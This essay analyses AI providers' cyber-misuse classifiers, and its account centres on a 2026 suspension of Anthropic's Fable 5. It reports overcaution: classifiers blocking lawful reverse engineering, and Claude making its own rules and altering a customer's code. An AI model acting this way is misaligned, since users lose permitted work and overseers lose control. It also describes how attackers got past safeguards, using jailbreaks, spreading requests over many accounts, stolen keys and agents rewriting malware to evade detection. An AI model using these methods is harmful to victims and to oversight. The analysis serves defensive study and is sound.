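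A clean result in this test is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, yet AISI's experts found one for its cyber safeguards. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness between the two tests. A more general explanation is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, including AISI's automated technique, and they describe their standard as a minimum that does not guarantee security.

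OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the newer Astra refused 91.5%. These numbers appear to measure the models' trained refusals. If so, Sol without the classifiers would answer about two in five of OpenAI's attack prompts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the complete system. This is weak evidence that the classifiers stopped many requests the model would have answered, because OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks.

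### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Unlike red-teamers, who ask test questions for a reward, criminals and spies attack real victims. Anthropic's threat reports describe some of the cases it found.

In 2025 one attacker used Claude Code to find ways into organisations, steal their data and write ransom notes. Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude* reported at least 17 victims, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demands from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic's monitoring identified the operation in June, after the attacker had already stolen data, and the company disclosed it in August. Anthropic banned the accounts and built new classifiers to recognise similar activity, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware*.

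Anthropic detected a larger operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins, with Claude doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past Claude's training for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained volume of their activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

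One of the attackers' problems was that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results.

These two cases from 2025 provide little evidence about the classifiers on Fable 5. Anthropic already had some cyber classifiers then, but by June 2026 it had added safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time on its most capable models. The cases mainly show whether the company could find an attacker after the attack had begun.

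Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The full version, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques before it was banned.

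Neither figure describes misusers in general. The researchers chose accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, which tends to leave out anyone a monitor stopped at the first request. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The score includes ratings from Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the score even if attackers behaved the same way. After the study, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques most common among the highest-risk accounts.

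The September 2026 report covers attackers who were faster and harder to remove. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation with more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and spent several days reverse engineering a drone's vision system.

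Other attackers in the report, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, stole AI access keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. One of the group's breaches went from first access to bulk data theft in hours, so a monitor that takes a day to find the attacker may be too late. A stolen key also makes the attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's, which weakens any safeguard that relies on knowing who holds an account.

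A determined misuser can also spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That is an average of about 55 requests per account, which is easy to mistake for ordinary use.

### Why nobody can calculate a miss rate

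All these cases come from the people whom Anthropic caught. The share of misusers that a monitor misses is

miss rate = M ÷ (D + M)

where D is the number it detects and M the number it doesn't. A threat report gives part of D and no information about M. If Anthropic had missed 92 attackers like the 832 in its study, the miss rate would be about 10%. If it had missed 8,320, the rate would be about 91%. The study would look the same in both cases.

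The same problem affects trends. A company that reports twice as many attackers may face twice as much misuse, or it may have become twice as good at finding it. The Day After AI states that safety systems prevented most harms, but supporting that claim would require a figure for M, which the article's account of bans and new classifiers doesn't include.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total includes bans for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. Even a total this large doesn't show what share of dangerous users the company banned.

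Anthropic may have enough information to estimate roughly how many attackers there are, including those its classifiers don't catch. Its investigators use outside leads, such as hacker forums and industry reports, to find misuse that its existing detection systems might miss. Biologists use two overlapping samples like these to estimate the size of an animal population. If classifiers found 600 attackers, outside leads found 300, and 200 appeared on both lists, the classifiers would have caught two-thirds of the attackers found through outside leads. If they caught the same share of all attackers, the total would be about 900.

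The estimate would probably be too optimistic. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attacker more likely to be on the other, but a careful attacker is likely to avoid both. A company could get a second estimate by hiring testers to behave like attackers in live traffic and counting how many of them its staff caught. This would test the whole usage monitor, including the human investigators, but only against attacks the testers thought of.

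### Higher costs and prevented harm

There is good evidence that classifiers make attacks harder. AISI now needs hours for attacks that once took it minutes. FAR.AI could break two flagship models for a few hundred dollars or less, but found no universal jailbreak of two others. Whether the added difficulty prevents harm depends on what the attacker stands to gain and where else they can get help.

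A bored teenager may give up after ten minutes, but a criminal who expects a ransom of $500,000 can easily afford six hours of an expert's time, or thirty. The top reward of $35,000 in Anthropic's bounty programme was enough to attract serious testers, but it is less than half of the lowest ransom demand in the 2025 extortion case, and a state intelligence service can spend far more. The comparison is rough because the bounty was for weapons classifiers, and breaking a cyber classifier may cost more or less.

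Because attackers can switch models, the extra cost that a safeguard imposes is at most

min(B, A + L)

where B is the cost of breaking the guarded model, A is the cost of getting help elsewhere, and L is what the attacker loses because the alternative is less capable. Suppose that another model costs $58 to break and that its weaker answers cost the attacker a further $500 in lost time. Raising the price of breaking the guarded model from $1,000 to $100,000 would then make no difference, because the attacker would pay $558 either way.

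An attacker also needs to find a universal jailbreak only once. A method that took thirty hours to develop may then work on hundreds of requests, and its discoverer can share or sell it. The company can limit the damage by finding and blocking the method quickly, so how fast it detects a jailbreak matters as well as how hard the jailbreak was to develop. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes how easily other people could obtain a method and how much skill they would need to use it.

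Once Anthropic finds an attacker, a ban can prevent further harm if the attacker still needs Claude. In Mali, according to The Next Web, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept working because it ran on other models on local computers. In the 2025 espionage case, the bans interrupted an operation that relied on Claude for most of its work. Anthropic also notified affected organisations, which could help them limit the damage even if the attackers moved to another model.

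Making misuse harder is more likely to prevent harm in biology than in cybersecurity. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without training needs correct, detailed answers to most of the steps in making a weapon and usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. A classifier that lets through answers to six out of ten questions could still stop the project. In cybersecurity, an intruder can test code by running it, and a single success may be enough to get into a network.

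Anthropic's published biology cases provide little direct evidence on whether classifiers stop determined misusers. The September report describes five cases, and the people involved were working scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. The company also says older models such as Opus 4 were too weak to give meaningful help with such work, so classifiers had little to prevent on those models.

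## Whether strictness follows danger or the provider's exposure

A classifier prevents little harm on a weak model, or on a strong one once other tools can do the same things. A provider guided by danger would therefore loosen its classifiers as other tools catch up, while one worried about blame would tighten them when the public or the government is paying attention. The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 is a good test because Anthropic's exposure rose sharply within about a day, while the evidence of added danger was thin.

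### The threshold rule

The earlier rule for when a block is worthwhile also shows how suspicious a request must look before a provider should stop it. With L for the harm if a malicious request gets an answer and C for the cost of blocking a harmless one, the rule is p × L > (1 − p) × C. Collecting the terms with p, the probability that the request is malicious, gives p × (C + L) > C, so the provider should block when

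p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that for society L is $1,000,000 and C is $100. The threshold is 100 ÷ 1,000,100, or 1 in 10,001. If the provider bears only a twentieth of each loss, its own L is $50,000 and its C is $5. Its threshold is 5 ÷ 50,005, which is also 1 in 10,001.

The figures are invented, but the two thresholds match whenever the provider bears the same fraction of both losses. A very strict classifier is therefore not proof of either concern for the public or self-protection. The factors that move the threshold are more informative.

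| What changes | Society's threshold | Provider's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Other models come to offer 99% of the same help | 1 in 101 | 1 in 10,001, if the provider would still get the blame |
| Bad publicity makes blame ten times as costly | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 100,001 |

In the second row, society's L falls to $10,000 because an attacker whom one provider turns away can get nearly all of the help elsewhere. The provider's exposure may not fall too, because reporters and regulators will ask which model the attacker used, and it is a weak defense at a hearing to say that another model would have done the same. In the third row, the attack is no more harmful than before, but the provider has more to lose.

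Real cases are harder to interpret than the table because publicity can raise the danger as well as the provider's exposure. Attackers learn how to use a jailbreak from news about it, which raises p. This is a sound reason to tighten the classifier only if L is above zero. When the model adds nothing to what attackers already have, L is zero and the threshold is C ÷ C, or 1, so no level of suspicion justifies a block.

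The number of blocks is also a poor measure of the threshold, because a more accurate classifier stops fewer harmless requests at the same threshold. Anthropic defended its biology safeguards' near-total block at launch by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, which amounts to a claim that L is very large. In August it cut the blocks sharply because it had a better classifier, without suggesting that biological weapons had become less harmful.

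### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that an external bug bounty and internal testing, totaling more than 1,000 hours, had produced no universal jailbreak. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" the day after release triggered a switch to a weaker model.

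The first public outcry was about excessive restriction. Critics attacked Anthropic for secretly degrading its answers to people who build language models, and by late Wednesday evening the company had promised to make the degradation visible. Publicity can therefore lead a provider to act in its users' interests as well as against them. In this case, though, Anthropic changed only what users could see, not the threshold.

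On Thursday evening Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors, called administration officials about a report by its researchers on a way to get around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies had also called by Friday morning, according to Axios. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it refused. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that the caller did not describe.

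The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, 12 June. It placed both models under export controls and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m., three days after the launch.

The order was poorly suited to the alleged problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access. It did address another concern officials reportedly had, that China might get hold of Mythos.

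### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass.

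Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Her judgement is respected in the field, though she read the report at Anthropic's request.

At the end of June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published its comparison of Fable with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the one exploit demonstration Amazon had obtained from Fable.

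Judged by uplift, the finding was close to worthless to an attacker. Anthropic's description of it as routine defensive work is more favorable to the company than its own rules are. Its July list includes exploit development among the work that Fable's classifiers should block, so judged by category, the classifier had let through something it was built to stop. Only the comparison with other models made the failure look harmless. Security teams do write such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and check that a fix works, but people planning attacks write them too.

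### The case for the government's caution

Officials had to judge a bypass of safeguards on a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release without them. Axios reported that an administration official did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, the Amazon report mattered because it showed that someone had bypassed the safeguards, regardless of what they then obtained from the model.

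Comparing the results with those of weaker models does not fully answer that argument, because the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers looked for. A technique that gets Fable to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, which would expose abilities that no weaker model could match. Testing this would require running the technique on software with flaws that only Fable or Mythos can find. Anthropic says in its post that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but it reports no such test.

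Acting early also had some appeal because the government could restore access within weeks, while nobody could recall an exploit that had reached a criminal group. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the ban would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

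The case for the order is weak on procedure. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the national security concern and that the government presented its evidence only verbally. If officials feared that the technique would work on harder flaws, they could have said so and asked for a test. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

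The security profession mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. It appeared on 14 June and had more than 40 signatures by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They argued that other leading models also had the issue Amazon had flagged, and that withdrawing Fable would hurt defenders more than attackers.

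The number of signatories later reached nearly 150. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Many signatories work for companies that use or sell such tools, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the people the safeguards are supposed to protect shared that interest.

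### A stricter classifier for a widely available capability

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. CyberScoop attributed the return to an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, a single filter aimed at the one technique Amazon had reported ended the 18-day standoff.

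Moussouris said during the suspension that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic expected its new classifier to produce more false positives, which supports her claim.

Nothing in Anthropic's findings suggests that L had risen. But the company's exposure had grown from some bad publicity to the loss of its most capable product in every market, at a time when it was reportedly considering a stock market listing. A company that set its classifiers by added danger alone would have left this one unchanged or even loosened it, whereas Anthropic tightened it. By the threshold rule, this is the clearest case so far of strictness following exposure.

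The fallback further reduces the safety benefit, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work, though Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards may stop some of them.

The change can be defended on safety grounds. If Anthropic could not rule out that the technique would also reach dangerous abilities, blocking it was prudent whatever Amazon had found with it. Anthropic did not make that argument. It maintained that the technique reached only a harmless part of the safety margin, and it warned in its June statement that recalling models over such findings "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

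Anthropic also did not choose the tighter classifier freely. The company had publicly disagreed with the order, and agreeing to new guardrails was its way back to the market. The episode is better evidence of what a government can obtain by threatening a provider than of what Anthropic would have done if left alone. A programmer whose debugging session triggers a false flag is affected the same way in either case. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not want to cross the White House. Another provider with that worry will block whatever might alarm an official, even when the same help is freely available elsewhere.

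According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI praised both the old and the new versions of the safeguards, so they do not seem to have found the original ones weak. If the old version already deserved that praise, the new filter could add little, and the case for the suspension looks weaker. But Anthropic, which benefits from the praise, reported it in the same post that announced the return of its product.

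Outsiders may have had trouble getting CAISI's own version. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He cited press reports that officials had told the centre to stop releasing its findings on advanced models. CAISI later took part in a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, and the results were made public, so the reported ban was either incomplete or temporary.

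### A scale that measures jailbreaks against existing tools

In early July Anthropic published a draft of what it calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It wrote the scale with partners that included Amazon, partly because neither companies nor governments had an agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak requires action. A jailbreak receives a score on four questions:

1. Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already within reach?
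2. Breadth: for how many different offensive tasks does the same technique work?
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The first question is about capability gain, and if that gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

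This closely matches the threshold rule. Capability gain corresponds to L. Discoverability and ease of use affect p because they affect how many attackers will try the technique. When L is zero, p no longer matters. Likewise, on the scale, a technique that gives attackers nothing new is informational, even if everybody knows about it.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same model behaviour drops from a severe rating in December 2021 to CJS-0 today because the available alternatives have changed.

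Measured this way, the Amazon technique would probably have rated CJS-0. The widely available models that Anthropic tested could match its results, so the available evidence showed no capability gain, even though ordinary-sounding prompts would have scored high for discoverability. An assessor who suspected that the technique could reach harder flaws might have scored it higher. The draft also lets assessors raise a level, but never lower it, when the calculation seems to underestimate real-world risk.

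The scale is good evidence that Anthropic's safety staff think in terms of added danger. It is weaker evidence about how the company sets its classifiers, because it governs how urgently Anthropic responds to a new jailbreak, and the width of the safety margin is a separate decision. Rating jailbreaks by uplift is sensible, but it also favours Anthropic, which proposed the scale at a convenient time. If governments had accepted such a standard in June, Anthropic could have answered Amazon's report by citing a score of zero.

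Anthropic seems to have kept using the scale. The system card for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, states that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the top level.

### Fewer blocks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

If exposure alone explained the strict classifiers, Anthropic would have had little reason to relax them after June. An official who had objected to one bypass could object to another, and few outsiders would have noticed continued false positives.

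Anthropic reduced false positives anyway. The Fable 5.1 system card says that the model's safeguards produced fewer of them than Fable 5's did at launch. The July classifier had raised false positives above that launch level, so Anthropic more than reversed the increase within two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

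Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1, citing the model's increased cyber capabilities. Its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Strictness therefore rose with capability across Anthropic's models at that time, as you would expect if danger determined strictness. But a company worried about bad publicity might do the same, because its most powerful model also attracts the most attention.

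Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early testing across its chat service, Claude Code and its office-work agent, Cowork. Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55%, according to Help Net Security. If the reductions reported for 5.1 and 5.2 applied to the same users and can be multiplied, 100 cybersecurity blocks on the original Fable 5 would have fallen to about 16.

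The underlying model had meanwhile become better at finding vulnerabilities. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2, the same model without Fable's blocks, found 14.4% more of them than Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's main test. Under a simple rule that a stronger model needs more blocks, blocking would have increased.

Anthropic attributes the fall in blocks to its classifiers getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which is plausible. If so, the threshold may not have moved, and the fall shows only that the company invested in making fewer mistakes. A provider that wanted only to protect itself from blame would have had no reason to spend the money.

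The provider might have had to reduce the interventions for commercial reasons. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In the threshold rule, departing customers raise the provider's own C, so concern for revenue could explain the reductions as well as concern for lawful users.

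Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before also needs an outside check. Three outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before release, but Help Net Security describes those tests as part of an assessment of the model's own unsafe behaviour. If red-teamers found Fable 5.2 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1, the 60% reduction would look more like the result of a lower standard than of a better classifier.

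Another test is to compare how strictly Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 handle the same security requests. According to a footnote reported by Mediasat, Mythos 5.2 has roughly the same cyber capability as Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations. If those evaluations reflect real attacks, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 add similar danger, and Fable 5.2 should be about as strict as Opus 5.5. Much stricter treatment of Fable would be hard to explain by added danger, but could be explained by the reputation that the Fable and Mythos names acquired in June.

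### What open-weight models change

Closed models from other companies are an unstable basis for measuring uplift, since their owners can add safeguards or withdraw them. In Anthropic's June comparison, five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's own, so the company could have removed much of that help itself. If each of ten providers concludes that its own block would prevent nothing because the other nine would still help, none of them blocks anything, although all ten together could prevent a great deal.

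The argument is stronger for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't ban them or take it back, and they can often reverse its training to refuse. Attackers can then keep using everything the model is capable of.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best public estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier. It puts the lag in cyber capability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

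The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and cryptography. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper end comes mainly from a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

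Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison, sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers tried again a few times. Price was no obstacle either. At advertised rates, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 on either Opus model, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

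These figures give a rough estimate of how long a block stays useful. By June, an unguarded model could do work that Opus 4.6 could do in February 2026, so blocking that level of work on Fable 5 prevented little from the day it went on sale. If a monitor's strictness followed danger, the provider would need to loosen it regularly, task by task, as open models caught up. The fall in blocks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is consistent with such loosening, but Anthropic attributes it to better classifiers.

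The estimate does not cover the hardest work, and AISI warns that it can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber capability that came in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI and CAISI tested the first candidate, Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3, on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it outperformed earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

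Danger therefore still justifies blocking advanced exploit development on a model like Fable, but it is much harder to justify blocking routine flaw-finding and program analysis on that basis. Open models can do some tasks that fall between these two, but more slowly or with more errors. Blocking those tasks still delays attackers somewhat, and those without much skill may give up.

AISI values the lag chiefly because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders can use that time only if the closed models will do the work. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, criticized the export controls on similar grounds in an email to SC Media during the June suspension, writing that policy binds defenders while attackers ignore it. If AISI's estimate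 holds, a classifier that stops both groups from finding new flaws delays attackers by at most 4 to 7 months, but it delays repairs for as long as the block lasts.

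## Reverse engineering and other lawful security work that gets blocked

Television owners, malware analysts and intruders who reverse-engineer a program do much the same work for most of the project. The differences between them often appear late in the conversation or not at all, so classifiers meant to stop cyberattacks also block people who are repairing their own devices or cleaning up after a break-in.

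### Why the work looks like an attack

People need a copy of a device's firmware, the software built into it, before they can analyse it. Some manufacturers offer one for download. According to CafeF, the firmware on log4j's Samsung television was encrypted, so the only option left was to open the case and connect to debugging ports on the circuit board to get root access, or full control of the system.

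The analyst then unpacks the copy and translates the programs inside it with a disassembler or a decompiler. A disassembler turns machine instructions into assembly language, while a decompiler produces pseudocode, which looks more like something a programmer would write (Niaura, 2026, *REA (Reverse Engineer Anything)*). The analyst also runs the program to see which files it reads, which operating system functions it calls and what memory it uses, as *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* (Tom's Hardware) explains for video games.

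Suppose that the analyst finds a function in a television that receives a device name over the home network. It copies the name into a space for 64 characters without checking the length. Four people could read this code and continue in different ways:

| Purpose | Question about the function | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | What format do its messages have? | Write a replacement app, or switch the function off |
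| Malware analysis | Did the manufacturer put it there, or an intruder? | Write a rule that detects it on other devices |
| Vulnerability research | Does a name longer than 64 characters crash it? | Report the flaw to the manufacturer |
| Exploit development | Which long name makes it run the sender's code? | Build a message that takes over the television |

The repairer, the malware analyst, the vulnerability researcher and the exploit developer all work with the same code and ask similar questions until someone asks how to abuse the missing check. The repairer and the malware analyst don't go on to ask that, but the vulnerability researcher may, because manufacturers often want proof that a flaw is real. Language models are most useful before that point. Decompiled code usually lacks the names its programmers chose, but Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes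 models as very good at reading it.

Sometimes the only difference between lawful security work and an attack is who owns the device. Many manufacturers lock owners out of a television's system settings, so an owner who wants to remove advertising may need to exploit a flaw in the set. An intruder could use the same code on a stranger's television. Matt Brown, a consultant at Brown Fine Security, used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his own propane tank, IBTimes UK reported. Commands like these could let an owner use the monitor without the manufacturer's app, or let a stranger within radio range interfere with it.

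For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic tries to separate requests by purpose. It lists "binary-based vulnerability scanning" among the requests that may fall back to Opus 4.8, but not reading binaries in general. The classifier still has to distinguish between the two when the material is the same. Because it checks everything the model reads, decompiler output can count toward a flag even if the user only asked why an app starts slowly.

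### The blocks of autumn 2026

In April 2026 the GitHub user morluto created Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), a free toolkit that connects coding agents to analysis programs such as Ghidra. The agents can operate these programs themselves instead of leaving each step to the user. Niaura reports that the project had about 330,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, by 19 October.

People have used AI to reverse-engineer products for repair and for copying. 404 Media's *'Reverse-Engineer Anything' Is the New Wild West of AI* described users removing advertisements from baby monitors and reviving exercise mirrors that had stopped working when the maker abandoned them. One user said Claude Code had removed 25 Xiaomi packages from his parents' television and written a new home screen. Another, who claimed to make guitar pedals, said he had decompiled three competitors' products in 72 hours and could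 in theory resell them.

Claude and Codex had already been used for a great deal of such work. The developer Maurice Heumann spent three months using both to rebuild the source code of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. By 30 September he had 17 agents working in parallel, mostly on Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and 83% of the rebuilt functions eventually matched the original byte for byte. The classifiers were therefore not blocking all analysis of binaries at that time.

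Claude Code users had nevertheless been reporting false flags since September. Cornelißen found complaints from one user analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer and another working on an old game with Ghidra. More reports followed in late October. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, told the site that his checks on software he was developing had gone smoothly until 31 October, and that he could continue after switching to Opus 4.8.

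Walton suspected a new rule against reverse engineering. The September complaints suggest that such a rule isn't the whole explanation, and REA's popularity alone would have produced more complaints. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of such sessions, growth from 1,000 to 20,000 sessions a week raises the number of false flags from 50 to 1,000, even if the classifier stays the same. Walton's before-and-after experience is better evidence of a change than the number of complaints, but a project near the classifier's threshold can also cross it because its files or the conversation changed.

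Anthropic's documentation confirms the switch to an older model. A ban on reverse engineering is only a rumour, and Cornelißen found no reply from Anthropic to the complaints about it.

The OpenAI case is less well documented. OpenAI closed log4j's account on 23 October, about two days after log4j began posting about the television. OpenAI's email offered an appeal but did not identify the activity it had labelled "Cyber Abuse". According to log4j, the work had triggered the safeguards of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, and the ban cost about $500.

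The main evidence linking the ban to the television is timing. CafeF notes that log4j did not mention the television in the post announcing the ban, and said elsewhere that they had been working on various executable files. OpenAI has not confirmed what it flagged. IBTimes UK found no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking caused any of the reported restrictions.

The work had some public value, whatever the reason for the ban. Nobody had independently verified log4j's claims about Samsung's data collection, but they were specific enough to test. Tom's Hardware reported that a Hugging Face engineer saw his own Samsung television open a microphone for five seconds and then not again for hours. He had modified the television, so an unmodified one might behave differently.

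On 24 October a user asked OpenAI to say publicly whether people may use a standard account to analyse firmware and get root access on their own devices. Two days later, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni gave a partial answer on X. He called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", said Codex had no prohibition against reverse engineering, and promised a fix.

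Gogineni's reply is credible, since OpenAI gains little from blocking television owners. But it was an engineer's post, not a policy, and according to OpenAI's published list, verified users still get fewer refusals for binary reverse engineering than everyone else. The difficulty of drawing a boundary also explains only why a classifier makes mistakes. OpenAI decided separately how to respond to a flag, and it could have rerouted doubtful requests instead of closing an account.

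404 Media collected the reports in a second article on 10 November, with a headline about AI companies cracking down. The next day, Cornelißen wrote that neither company had an official ban and that OpenAI had made no formal statement. IBTimes UK also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a project for modifying games and other software, has closed, but says nobody has established a connection.

The changes since then have been general, such as the drop in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. In late November Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said the company was working to reduce "overcaution" in future models, according to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*. He was responding to a dating company's complaint that Claude had changed its code. His explanation, that Claude can become too attached to rules it makes for itself on long tasks, describes a different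 fault from a false flag by a classifier.

### The rule against recreating games

During this episode, Anthropic also introduced a restriction that it did acknowledge. On 30 October, Addy Osmani confirmed two prompt sentences that steer Opus 5.5 away from recreating someone else's specific game, for intellectual property reasons. Claude was still meant to help with original games, games in an established genre and games built from the user's own designs, and Osmani invited developers to send him projects that it had wrongly refused.

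An X user called Chasm had posted what may be the two sentences. In that version, Claude should not rebuild a specific existing game "even if it is renamed or called original". Osmani did not confirm the wording.

Both large publishers and very small studios had reasons to want such a rule. One of Heumann's videos was removed after the copyright owner reported it. Tom's Hardware reported that scammers were threatening to turn small studios' free demos into complete games before the studios could release their own. Protecting a studio with a handful of employees looks more like preventing harm than avoiding a lawsuit, because such a studio is unlikely to sue Anthropic. But the rule also protects large publishers, which could sue.

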